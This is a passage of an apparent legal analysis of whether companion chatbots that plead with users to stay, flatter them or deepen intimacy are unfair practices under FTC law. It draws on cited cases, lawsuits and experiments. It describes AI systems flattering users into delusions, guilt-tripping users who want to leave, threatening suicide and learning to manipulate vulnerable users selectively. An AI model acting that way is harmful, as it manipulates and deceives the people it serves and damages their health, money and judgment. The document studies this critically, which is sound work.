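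The commissioners unanimously reversed him in July 2016. Perkins Coie's *FTC Holds Its Unfairness Claim Does Not Require Probable or* quotes their view that disclosing medical information causes harms that are "neither economic nor physical in nature" but still real and substantial. The commissioners relied partly on expert testimony about embarrassment and damage to reputation. They also found that leaving the file exposed was likely to injure people later.

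LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which suspended the order in November 2016 while it considered the case. The court doubted both parts of the FTC's reasoning. It said it was "not clear" that the statute covered intangible harms like these, and cited a Senate report stating that emotional impact alone should not make an injury unfair (quoted in WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD*). The judges also wrote that they did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood" (Password Protected, *LabMD Successfully Delays During Appeal*, 2016).

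The final decision in 2018 left the injury question open. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had unfairly invaded its patients' privacy, then threw out the FTC's order because it did not identify any particular practice that LabMD had to stop. The court's 2016 doubts are therefore a preliminary view and not a holding, but they are the closest a federal appeals court has come to a warning about cases based on emotional harm.

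Tjoflat added the requirement that an unfair practice violate a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. In LabMD's case, he thought the FTC was relying on the common law of negligence. The FTC could rely on negligence in a chatbot case too, at least if someone had suffered physical harm or needed medical treatment. Courts have traditionally been more reluctant to compensate people for negligence that causes only distress.

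The dispute over "likely" matters a great deal for chatbots because the risk to any single user may be tiny. Suppose an app has a million users and each has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious breakdown because of it. On average, ten users would have one, and the chance that nobody would is below one in 20,000. Injury to at least one consumer is therefore almost certain, even though it is very unlikely for any particular consumer. Section 5(n) refers to injury "to consumers", in the plural, and the result in *International Harvester* fits the group reading, although the FTC had actual burns to rely on in that case. The uncertainty in *LabMD* was different because there was one leaked file, and it was quite possible that no criminal would ever use it.

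### Harassment and humiliation

The FTC has gone furthest toward treating psychological harm as injury in a case about children. The Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022), filed for the FTC, accused Epic Games of unfairly turning on voice and text chat by default in *Fortnite*, a video game with more than 400 million players. The default put children and teenagers in live contact with strangers. The complaint alleged that players had bullied, threatened and sexually harassed them, and that the game had exposed them to "psychologically traumatizing issues, such as suicide and self-harm".

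Much of the evidence came from Epic's own files. In May 2018 an employee counted 834 support requests from the previous year that contained the words "kill myself" and 485 that contained "suicide". Some came from players whom others had told to kill themselves. One parent wrote that it "shook" a nine-year-old "to the core" when a stranger said over the game that he would kill himself that night. Epic's staff had urged the company since 2017 to turn voice chat off by default.

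Epic's role was to connect these children with the people who harmed them. A chatbot company would be more directly involved, because its own product produces the words. Still, the Epic case doesn't clearly establish that emotional harm alone is enough, because the government also alleged that adults had used the game to blackmail children and lure them into meetings for sex, which are clearly dangers to health and safety. The FTC announced that Epic would have to change its default settings, but the case settled, so no court ruled on whether the psychological harm alone would have been enough.

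The FTC's cases about intimate photographs also involved both emotional and other harms. Craig Brittain, who settled with the agency in 2015, had run a website that posted nude pictures of women without their consent, often with their names and contact details. In 2018 the FTC and Nevada won a court order shutting down a similar site, MyEx.com. Humiliation was the most obvious harm in these cases, but the FTC could also point to harassment by strangers, danger to the victims' jobs, and the hundreds of dollars that the sites demanded to take pictures down.

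In each case the FTC cited emotional suffering together with danger or financial harm, much as its 1980 footnote suggested. A chatbot case would be stronger if it did the same.

### Which chatbot harms are strongest in law

Death and self-harm are the easiest harms to classify as substantial injury, since a risk to life is plainly a health and safety risk. The parties would dispute whether the chatbot caused the harm, and whether its emotional escalation or only the lack of a safety response was to blame. If a chatbot begs a suicidal user to keep talking to it instead of calling a friend, the escalation may be part of the cause.

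Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, is suing OpenAI in a case that involves hospital treatment. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, he used ChatGPT for work for about two years without trouble. In spring 2025 he began discussing physics with it, and it allegedly told him that his theory of faster-than-light travel was one of the most robust ever proposed. When he mentioned a talk with his mother that had grounded him, it allegedly told him that she had looked at him "like you were still 12". He sent it 1,460 messages in 48 hours.

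Irwin alleges that he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025, that he had no earlier psychiatric history, and that he lost his home. A psychiatrist allegedly diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". The hospital stays his lawyers give dates for add up to about 53 nights rather than 63 days, but if the allegations are otherwise true, the injury is clearly substantial with either figure.

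Causation is harder to prove. A doctor's opinion is evidence, and the chat logs show what the model wrote. But people in a manic state often sleep little and pursue grand projects, so the 1,460 messages could be a symptom of the illness as well as a cause. Irwin had also gone through a painful breakup the previous December. Even so, the chatbot could have worsened an episode that had already begun, and showing that it did so substantially might be enough for the FTC.

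Lost money is the injury the FTC deals with most often. Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, alleges this kind of injury in another suit against OpenAI, also set out in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Within weeks it had allegedly persuaded him that he had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and when he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy."

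Brooks says he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day, and warned several government agencies about his discovery. He stopped believing in it after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero. He alleges damage to his finances, career and reputation. He also bought a subscription after ChatGPT allegedly urged him to because "the upgrade will remove friction", which fits the usual model of consumer injury especially well.

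Under California's unfair competition law, Brooks claims the subscription fee as his economic loss. The fee is small compared with the other losses he describes, but it is easy to prove. The larger losses need better evidence than the complaint provides. One passage refers to "her job and apartment" and another calls him "Allan Madden", which suggests that his lawyers reused text from a different client's case. It would therefore be unwise to cite the lost apartment as one of Brooks's losses.

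Both men describe flattery more than pleading, but they allege that the praise drew them in and kept them using the chatbot, which would make it emotional escalation.

Dependence on a chatbot and withdrawal from other people are much less certain to count as legal injuries. Someone who stops seeing friends may be losing something more valuable than a subscription fee, but a court might call the loss subjective or say that the person chose different company. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, the woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide described real fear but did not mention losing money or getting medical treatment. Her case may be extreme enough for the exception in the 1980 footnote but still lack the tangible injury it also requires.

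A regulator could strengthen its case by looking for the effects of dependence, such as lost sleep, failed courses, missed work or therapy bills. It should not assume that the test is easier to meet when the user is vulnerable. In 1980 the FTC wrote that it would act against undue influence over susceptible people only in cases involving "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury".

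Lost time is the weakest claim of substantial injury. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the outright plea kept people in the chat about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If an hour of someone's time is worth $20, that is about 14 cents. A user would have to hear the plea roughly once a week for a year to lose the $7 an Orkin customer lost, and $7 was worth more in the 1980s. The total could still be large for an app with millions of users. But Orkin's customers lost money, while people open a companion app to spend time on it, and some will have enjoyed the extra 26 seconds.

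### What the trial and the prevalence figures show

Individual stories can't establish how often a chatbot causes harm. Randomized trials are the usual way to test causation, and researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

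These results are far from proof that a warmer chatbot injures people. Users of the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and dependent than users of the text version, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but also with less dependence.

Critics of chatbots often cite the finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the trial's participants chose how much to use it beyond five minutes a day, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier.

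Even a perfectly run trial of this size would probably miss a rare, severe harm. If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one out of 10,000 users during the four weeks, there would be about a 91 percent chance that none of the 981 participants had one. The researchers would have needed about 30,000 participants to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The trial is therefore useful evidence about ordinary loneliness, but it provides almost no evidence about the kind of injury Irwin alleges.

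OpenAI's estimates cover far more people. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15 percent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law Project cites the first two figures in Brooks's complaint. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. The groups may overlap, so adding them together could count some people more than once.

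These numbers are alarming, but they count everyone who showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in the same state without it. Some may have turned to it because they were already desperate, and it may have helped some of them. Measuring the harm ChatGPT caused requires comparing what happened to these people with what would have happened without it, and the percentages don't measure the latter.

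The estimates are also sensitive to mistakes because the signs are so rare. If an automated detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, more than OpenAI's entire estimate for psychosis and mania. The estimate isn't necessarily too high, since a detector can also miss people.

If ChatGPT had caused or seriously worsened 1 percent of the 560,000 possible cases of psychosis or mania, that would be 5,600 people in a single week. The finding of substantial injury in *International Harvester* was based on harm to twelve people over four decades. With so many people at risk, even a weak causal effect could amount to substantial injury, but a regulator would still have to show that the effect exists and that escalation, rather than some other feature of the chatbot, causes it.

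### Applying the condition to the three chatbots

In Case A, the companion pleads when its user says goodbye. On present evidence, this probably does not cause substantial injury to most adults, because they lose less than a minute and perhaps some peace of mind. A regulator could try to add up the minutes across millions of users, but that would stretch the concept of a small harm to many people further than Orkin did. The regulator's case would be stronger if the company's records showed that a group of users regularly tried to leave late at night, gave in to the pleading and stayed for hours. Losing that much sleep is a health problem, so the FTC would no longer be asking a court to treat emotional harm alone as substantial injury.

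The assistant in Case B, which grows more intimate over several weeks, could do much more damage. Its user already talks to it for hours each night, and the Irwin and Brooks allegations suggest how a similar pattern might end in hospitalization or serious financial loss. A small number of well-documented injuries could be enough under *International Harvester*. But causation is hardest to prove here, because the user's marriage was already in difficulty and the change was gradual. If the FTC can show only that the user became attached and saw less of other people, the 1980 statement and the doubts the Eleventh Circuit expressed in *LabMD* would count against its case.

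Case C, in which the companion pleads with a user who wants to cancel a paid plan, is the easiest of the three. Suppose the plan costs $15 a month and the pleading leads 20,000 people to pay for one more month that they did not want. Their combined loss of $300,000 is the ordinary kind of injury the FTC pursues, and measuring it requires no psychiatric evidence. The company could answer that some of these people changed their minds and were glad they stayed. The FTC would have to separate them from the people who gave in and regretted it. It could perhaps compare how many users cancel when the companion pleads with how many cancel when it simply confirms the request, and then check how many of those who stayed kept using the app.

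## Whether users can reasonably avoid the harm

Even a stay in a psychiatric hospital is not an unfair injury under section 5(n) if the user could reasonably have avoided it. Chatbot companies can argue that anyone can close an app. That argument is strong when a companion chatbot begs a contented adult for five more minutes, but much weaker when the user doesn't realize that anything is wrong.

### How courts decide what is avoidable

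In 1980 the FTC said it did not expect people to avoid injury by expensive means, such as hiring experts to test products before buying them, even though such steps could in theory prevent almost any injury. Courts have since defined "reasonably avoidable" more precisely. Under the Eleventh Circuit's *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), an injury counts as reasonably avoidable if consumers have reason to expect it and a way to prevent it, or if they know of a way to limit the damage afterward and can reasonably use it.

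Orkin's customers could not have anticipated the harm, because nothing in their contracts indicated that the pest control company would raise its fixed fee. They also had no reasonable way to mitigate it afterward. Orkin reversed the increase for some customers who complained, but it didn't tell the others that complaining might work. The company argued that customers could have switched to a competitor, but it had no evidence that any competitor would have guaranteed the same price for life. More than 42,000 customers, about a fifth of those Orkin had notified, did cancel, for reasons not in the record. The increase was still unfair, because customers who left had to give up the fixed fee Orkin had promised.

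The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks whether consumers had a "free and informed choice". Its decision in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (2010) concerned Qchex, a website that created checks without properly verifying that users controlled the bank accounts. The company froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud, which had produced checks totaling over $400 million. Qchex argued that victims could have limited their losses by contacting their banks. The court disagreed, because some victims probably never noticed the withdrawals and the others needed a "substantial investment of time, trouble, aggravation, and money" to get reimbursed.

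A federal trial judge, John Coughenour, reasoned similarly in 2016 about Amazon, which had billed parents for things their children bought inside apps. Prices ranged from 99 cents to $99.99 (EdWeek Market Brief's *Amazon Faces Judgment in Case Over In-App Fees for Children*). Amazon argued that a reasonable customer would have noticed the risk and avoided it. According to the FTC, the judge replied that most customers did not know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and that the apps were labeled "FREE". Refunds did not solve the problem, because the time customers spent seeking them was a further injury. The judge found Amazon liable without a trial but refused to issue an injunction against future violations (Proskauer's *FTC Prevails in Action Against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016)).

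The best precedent for a chatbot company is probably the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada* (2012). Gary Davis applied online for a Best Buy credit card and ticked a box accepting terms he had not read, which disclosed a possible annual fee. The fee turned out to be $59. He could have had it refunded by closing the account within 90 days without using the card, but he worried about his credit score and paid the fee for five years without ever activating the card. Davis sued under California law, but part of his claim depended on section 5 of the FTC Act, so the court applied the federal test. It held that he could have avoided the fee both before and after he applied. Canceling only had to be "reasonably possible", even if it was not "convenient or costless".

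Davis and Amazon's customers differ mainly in what the companies had told them. The bank had shown Davis the fee and told him to read carefully, while the parents had downloaded an app labeled as free. A company that warned new users of its companion app that the characters may beg them to stay would be closer to the bank's position.

### "You can always close the app"

A company arguing that users can reasonably avoid the harm needs more than the fact that nothing in a chatbot physically stops them from leaving. Its argument also requires that users had reason to expect the harm or noticed it early enough to act, that they were free to decide to leave, and that recognizing manipulation helps at least somewhat in resisting it.

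People who download a companion app expect affection, and many have read that some companions are clingy. The Amazon ruling depended partly on how new in-app purchases were, so a company's defense may improve as the public learns more. Still, knowing that a companion may be clingy is different from expecting to lose months of sleep. The FTC made a similar distinction in *International Harvester*, and the Eleventh Circuit repeated it in a footnote. To avoid harm, people must know the physical steps to take and also "understand the necessity of actually taking those steps". Chatbot users know how to close an app, just as the farmers in that case knew how to leave a fuel cap closed, but they may not understand why they need to.

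Users of general assistants have even less warning. If Jacob Irwin's account is true, he had worked with ChatGPT for two years without trouble, so he had no reason to expect what followed.

Harm that develops slowly also gives the user no obvious moment to act. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants flagged only 4 percent of the sycophantic messages but followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with sycophancy, more than for any other tactic. They noticed a chatbot's claims to human feelings or experiences 14 percent of the time. These were short tasks about travel and a work presentation, so they are weak evidence about a relationship lasting months. Gradual harm also usually becomes visible at some point. A person who is still talking to a chatbot at 3 a.m. every night is probably aware of the habit, and a company could argue that any further harm was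 avoidable. That argument is less persuasive if the user has lost touch with reality by then.

A plea made when a user says goodbye raises a different problem. A shopper can avoid most advertising by doing nothing, but the companion's plea tries to reverse a decision the user has already made. De Freitas and colleagues tested such pleas under conditions that made leaving easy. They told participants in advance that they could leave after the companion's reply, and they displayed a prominent "End Conversation" button. The pleas still kept people longer, even though most of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go.

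The same experiment also helps the companies. After the outright plea, the standard deviation of the time people stayed was 91 seconds, more than twice the average. That suggests most people left quickly and a few stayed for several minutes. Most adults, then, seem able to avoid the harm by closing the app. A regulator would have to focus on the few who stay and find out why.

Recognizing manipulation doesn't reliably protect people from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them toward a product and still often chose it. In their own experiment, one kind of warning helped participants resist manipulation without making them better at identifying the manipulative messages. These results weaken the claim that alert users are safe, but they don't show that people are unable to resist. The legal question is what consumers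 could reasonably have done, and the court thought Davis could have canceled his card even though he didn't.

### Influence that persuades and influence that obstructs

Sellers try to influence people all the time. A charity shows a hungry child to make viewers feel guilty, and a television series ends an episode on a cliffhanger. Neither is usually an unfair practice. The FTC wrote in 1980 that it does not bring cases to "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions". It said sellers obstruct free choice when, for example, they withhold information that buyers need, coerce them, or exploit highly susceptible people.

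One way to distinguish persuasion from obstruction is by what happens to a person who ignores the seller. The homeowner who ignored the furnace company's servicemen was left without a working furnace, while a user who ignores "I want to say one more thing" misses only a sentence. By this measure, nearly all of the farewell messages in the audit are persuasion, even those in which the companion grabs the user's arm, since this happens only in text.

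The ability to leave is a weaker test of whether users can avoid the harm when they have false beliefs about what will happen if they do. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself was frightened. If she believed even partly that something would suffer or die, she was making her decision on false information. A user who regarded the same threat as fiction would not be misled in this way. The more a plea depends on the belief that the chatbot can suffer, the closer it comes to deception, and the less it matters that the user could always have left.

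Repeated pleas make the harm harder to avoid. A companion that answers every goodbye with another plea makes the user choose between staying and being rude, and many people are reluctant to be rude. Among the participants who kept writing to De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot after a manipulative message, 42.8 percent replied politely. One participant whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Still, a court would probably expect an ordinary adult to be able to leave a conversation with a computer program, even if leaving felt rude.

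The 1980 statement also covers a seller who takes advantage of an obstacle that already exists. A regulator could argue that loneliness is such an obstacle and that companion apps exploit it. But by that reasoning, dating services and much of advertising would also be unfair. The argument is more convincing when the user has a specific impairment that the company can detect.

### Whose ability to avoid the harm counts

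Section 5(n) refers to injuries that are not reasonably avoidable "by consumers themselves", but it doesn't specify which consumers. That could decide a chatbot case, because most companion chatbots will pass if the standard is the typical adult, but many more could fail if it is the group that suffers the injury.

Deception law has a clearer rule. California courts judge an advertisement by its effect on a reasonable consumer unless it "targets a particular disadvantaged or vulnerable group", a standard that the Ninth Circuit quoted in Davis's case. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC similarly considers how a reasonable member of the targeted group would react.

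Older cases suggest that, when judging unfairness, the FTC may consider the people a practice reaches even if the company was not targeting them. In a 1973 case that the FTC cites as an example of a safety risk, Philip Morris had given out free razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. Most adults can handle a razor blade safely, and the company was presumably not targeting small children. But the case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the theory.

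A chatbot can learn to treat vulnerable users differently even if no employee chose to target them. Williams and Carroll trained models that learned to find the few susceptible users and manipulate only them. If a company's chatbot behaved this way, it would be less convincing for the company to argue that it doesn't target anyone because its chatbot is available to everyone.

The argument that users cannot reasonably avoid the harm is weakest for adults in ordinary circumstances. They can expect some emotional pressure from a companion app, and they can leave, as most do. The FTC would need to show an additional obstacle, such as a harm that develops before the user can notice it or a false belief that the chatbot encourages.

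Minors have a better argument that they cannot reasonably avoid the harm. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a manufacturer whose candy was sold to children as a gamble, partly because children could not protect themselves. The case concerned unfair competition and came 60 years before Congress wrote the present test, but the reasoning is still relevant. Since a 17-year-old can close an app as easily as an adult can, the argument has to be that teenagers are worse at judging when they should.

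Parents have even less warning of harm from a chatbot than they had of the in-app charges in the Amazon case, which weakens the argument companies may make that parents can protect their children. The judge in that case found that the parents, who were the customers, had no reason to expect the charges. An in-app purchase eventually appears on a credit card bill, while a teenager's nightly conversations with a free companion may leave nothing for a parent to notice.

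**People in crisis, or with a condition that impairs judgment**, may know how to leave a conversation but see no reason to. The FTC described a similar problem in 1980, when it discussed a company that had promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. The agency banned those advertisements entirely, instead of requiring fuller disclosure, partly because such patients were especially susceptible. By the same logic, an on-screen notice is poor protection for someone in a manic state who sends hundreds of messages a day, as Irwin allegedly did.

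The company could reply that it cannot diagnose everyone who logs in and that the illness took away the user's judgment. This is a fair answer if the conversation contains no sign of a crisis, but it is less convincing from a company that can detect such signs, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many of its weekly users showed possible psychosis or suicidal planning. If the company can see the danger and the user can't, it is hard to argue that the user could reasonably have avoided the harm.

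### What California and New York require

Two states have written laws specifically for companion chatbots. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October, requires companies to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. The law does not explain how to apply this test, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure* (2025) suggests that companies give the notice even when they think most users already know the companion is artificial.

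SB 243 protects minors more than adults, but only if the company knows that the user is a minor. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the company must then disclose that the chatbot is AI. It must also remind the user, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A teenager who signs up with a false birth date may therefore get neither the disclosure nor the reminders.

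The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that companies must maintain procedures for all users to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and to direct people to crisis helplines. Companies must also disclose that companions may not be suitable for some minors. Starting in July 2027, they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue, according to the bill's digest in the California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots*.

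An earlier version of SB 243 came much closer to regulating emotional escalation. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have required break reminders for users of every age. The legislature dropped the engagement rule and limited the reminders to known minors, so the enacted law does not forbid a companion chatbot from begging an adult to stay in a conversation.

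New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. A company must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The law does not require reminders to take a break. The company must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general enforces the law.

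California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed bills to protect children online. They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A limit that ends the session would protect a child more directly than a reminder, because the child would not have to decide to stop.

### Whether notices, reminders and parental controls help

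Most users of companion apps already know they are talking to an AI, so an "I am an AI" notice gives them no new information. De Freitas and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI companion, and the pleas still worked. A notice could help users who have come to believe that the chatbot is conscious and will suffer without them. But it doesn't disclose that the chatbot may plead, whereas the terms in Davis's case disclosed the fee he complained about.

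The three-hour interval is also poorly suited to the problem. Companion chatbots send pleading messages when the user tries to leave, which is often long before the first reminder is due. Longer sessions would include more reminders, but the chatbot's replies could weaken their effect. Allan Brooks alleges that he used ChatGPT for 14 hours a day, and even then he would have seen only about four reminders daily. According to his complaint, ChatGPT's replies overcame his repeated doubts, so they might also have led him to dismiss a reminder.

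The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggests that the timing of a warning matters. It divided participants into five groups of about 30 people each. Participants with no protection followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations that contained dark patterns. When a separate program displayed a warning each time it detected manipulation, participants followed 53.7 percent. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no warning. Briefing people about dark patterns in advance did not significantly help either. Because the groups were small, the study could easily have missed modest benefits.

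These results suggest that a general notice at sign-up or a fixed reminder every few hours may not protect users well. Even with the most effective warning, participants followed more than half of the manipulative recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance can slow this down. The experiment also did not involve attachment, and a person may find it easier to reject a hotel that a chatbot recommends than to leave a companion they love.

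A company could add warnings like the ones that worked. But a company that can detect a plea well enough to warn the user about it could also remove the plea.

Parental controls depend on parents knowing about them and turning them on. Orkin's unadvertised exceptions did not make its fee increase avoidable, because customers learned of them only if they complained. In the *Fortnite* case, the government alleged that Epic eventually added a switch to turn off voice chat but made it hard to find. Controls on by default for minors would give a company a much better defense than optional ones hidden in a settings menu.

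Notices may still help companies in court more than they help users avoid harm. Davis lost partly because he ignored terms that many people would have ignored. If a companion app said clearly at sign-up that its characters may urge users to stay, and offered a switch to prevent this, the harm would probably be reasonably avoidable for ordinary adults, even if few of them used the switch.

### Applying the condition to the three chatbots

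In Case A, where the companion pleads at every goodbye, most adults can probably avoid the harm. The first plea may surprise them, but it takes less than a minute, and after that they know what to expect. They can close the app without saying goodbye or switch to one that doesn't plead. The FTC might reply, following *Orkin*, that users who switch would lose a companion that remembers months of conversation. But Orkin had broken a promise to its customers, and a companion app has usually not promised to let users leave without pressure. The FTC's argument is considerably stronger if the company knows that the user is 14, or if the companion pleads with someone who has just mentioned suicide.

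Case B is the strongest of the three on this condition. A person who starts using an assistant for work emails has little reason to expect an intimate relationship with it, much as Amazon's customers had little reason to expect charges in a free app. No single message marks the point to stop, and flattery is the tactic that people seem to notice least. The company's best answer is that someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night must eventually notice the change. That may defeat a claim for later harm, but not for earlier harm. The gradual change that makes the harm difficult to avoid also makes it difficult to prove that the assistant caused it, which weakens the FTC's case on injury.

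Case C looks weaker here than it did on injury. The user knows about the fee, has already decided to cancel and can ignore the plea. If the cancel button works and the companion pleads only once, a court that follows *Davis* would probably find that an adult could have avoided paying for another month. The user can also cancel the next day, although that may not get the $15 back. The outcome could change if the companion keeps pleading after the user refuses, or if the user has to get through the conversation to reach the cancel button. The company would then be obstructing the cancellation as well as arguing against it, and the FTC has often sued over subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

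## Weighing the harm against the benefits

A practice can cause serious, unavoidable injury and still not be legally unfair if it does more good than harm. A companion chatbot that causes some users to lose sleep may comfort many others, and section 5(n) requires the FTC to consider that comfort.

In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC said it would call a practice unfair only if it was "injurious in its net effects". It gave the example of a seller who leaves out complex technical data, which gives buyers less information but may also lower the price. With chatbots, benefits to consumers might include comfort, entertainment or a lower price, and benefits to competition might include new companies entering the market. The cost of a remedy also weighs against finding a practice unfair.

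The FTC does not always have to quantify a practice's harms and benefits. Maureen Ohlhausen's *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor* (2016), an essay she wrote as an FTC commissioner, quotes the Senate report on the bill that became section 5(n). According to the report, a numerical analysis would sometimes be unnecessary or impossible, but the agency was expected to gather reasonably available evidence.

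### The tractor or the warning label

The result depends heavily on what the FTC weighs. In *International Harvester*, it weighed twelve injuries against what anyone had gained from the missing warning, rather than against the usefulness of 1.3 million tractors, which would easily have outweighed them. The gain was mainly the money the company saved by not giving a warning. Its eventual warning campaign of letters and advertisements cost $2.8 million, or a little over $2 per tractor. The FTC thought a clear sentence in the manual might have been enough, but it used the larger figure to be cautious and still found that the injuries outweighed the savings.

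The commissioners argued about this choice in 2014, when Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a case over children's purchases inside apps. After a parent typed a password to approve one purchase, a child could make more for 15 minutes without the password, and the password prompt didn't mention this. The *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) explains that the FTC objected to Apple's failure to disclose the 15-minute window, not to the window itself. Apple could have disclosed it with "a few words on an existing prompt".

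Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented in a statement that the FTC published with the settlement. He argued that people buy Apple products partly for their uncluttered screens, so an extra notice makes the product worse for everyone who sees it. To estimate how many people the notice would help, he assumed $325 million in unauthorized purchases, which was ten times the refund and about 0.08 percent of Apple's device sales. If the notice spared 0.08 percent of customers a half-hour refund request, and half an hour was worth $11.95, the average saving was about one cent. The notice would therefore do more harm than good if the annoyance to everyone else amounted to more than a penny per transaction.

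Ohlhausen, who voted for the settlement, kept Wright's formula and the assumed harm of $325 million but changed the denominator. She thought it made more sense to compare unauthorized purchases with App Store sales than with the price of phones, which put the share at 4.6 percent. The notice was then worthwhile if it cost customers less than 58 cents per transaction, about sixty times the previous break-even point, and Apple had to show it only once per device.

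The narrow comparison fits the text of the law better. Section 5(n) concerns the injury an "act or practice" causes, and the 1980 statement refers to benefits that the same practice "also produces". Ohlhausen adds that weighing a company's whole product line would favor large companies, because the benefits of a popular enough product could outweigh almost any injury. Wright also counted benefits earlier in the test, when he asked whether the injury was substantial. Ramirez and Brill objected that this merged two conditions the law keeps separate.

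In the 2016 case about in-app purchases, Amazon argued that its customers benefited from not having to enter a password. According to the FTC, the judge replied that a company can offer a streamlined experience and also obtain informed consent. This implies that a benefit does little to justify a harmful practice if the company could provide the benefit another way. Truth on the Market's blog post *FTC v Amazon* (2016) criticizes the court for treating asking for consent as "all benefit and no cost", although Amazon had built its business on one-click buying.

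If a court follows these cases, it will ask what users gain when a companion chatbot pleads with them not to say goodbye, and the value of the chatbot as a whole will matter much less. But this narrow comparison also limits the FTC to counting injuries that the plea causes, which probably excludes a hospital stay that followed months of flattery.

The tractor and Apple cases were also easier because a notice would have solved the problem, whereas removing pleas from a language model might change other things users like about it.

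### How the comparison can change the answer

Suppose a companion app has a million adult users, who on average value it at $10 a month more than they pay for it. Whenever they say goodbye, the app pleads with them to stay. These pleas cause 20,000 users to regularly lose sleep, which costs each of them $50 a month in health and work, or $1 million a month in total. Another 100,000 users enjoy hearing that the companion will miss them, which is worth $2 a month to each. Removing the pleas would cost the company $100,000 a month. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the app does no other harm.

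| What the FTC weighs | Monthly harm | Monthly benefits and remedy costs | Does the harm outweigh them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole app | $1 million | $10 million | No |
| The plea alone | $1 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| The plea alone, if removing it makes the app 10 percent less valuable to everyone | $1 million | $1.3 million | No |

The first two rows differ only in the choice of comparison, which is the dispute in the Apple case. In the third row, the FTC uses the narrow comparison and still loses, because the remedy damages the rest of the product. In this example, the company should win if removing the pleas reduces the companion's value by more than 70 cents per user, or 7 percent. So even under the FTC's preferred method, a company can defend itself by showing that its chatbot's warmth and pleading come from the same source.

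### What companions do for lonely people

Some of the evidence that companion apps help people comes from researchers who have also criticized them. De Freitas and colleagues, who audited how the apps handle farewells, cite earlier research, including their own, that found talking to a companion can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In one earlier study, they asked 314 people to talk to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week.

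A week-long study can show that people feel better after a conversation, but not whether they are less lonely a year later or have stopped calling their friends. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, the early advantage of the voice versions faded among heavy users, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

If the comparison includes the whole product, even a modest benefit for each user could be important. De Freitas and colleagues say companion apps have hundreds of millions of users worldwide. If small harms to that many people can add up to a substantial injury, the small comforts they receive should be added up too.

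The loneliness research does much less to justify pleading. Sessions in the week-long study had a fixed length. If 15 minutes a day with a companion can make someone less lonely, pleading for more time isn't necessary to provide that benefit. A company would need evidence that the plea itself helps, for example that lonely users feel better when a companion seems sorry to see them go. Some probably do, but in the farewell experiment, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

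The benefits to competition also look small. Pleading may help a new app keep enough users to survive, and revenue from longer sessions may help keep it free. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues audited them. But pleading makes it harder for users to leave for a rival, and it puts apps that let people go at a disadvantage even when the pleading app offers nothing better.

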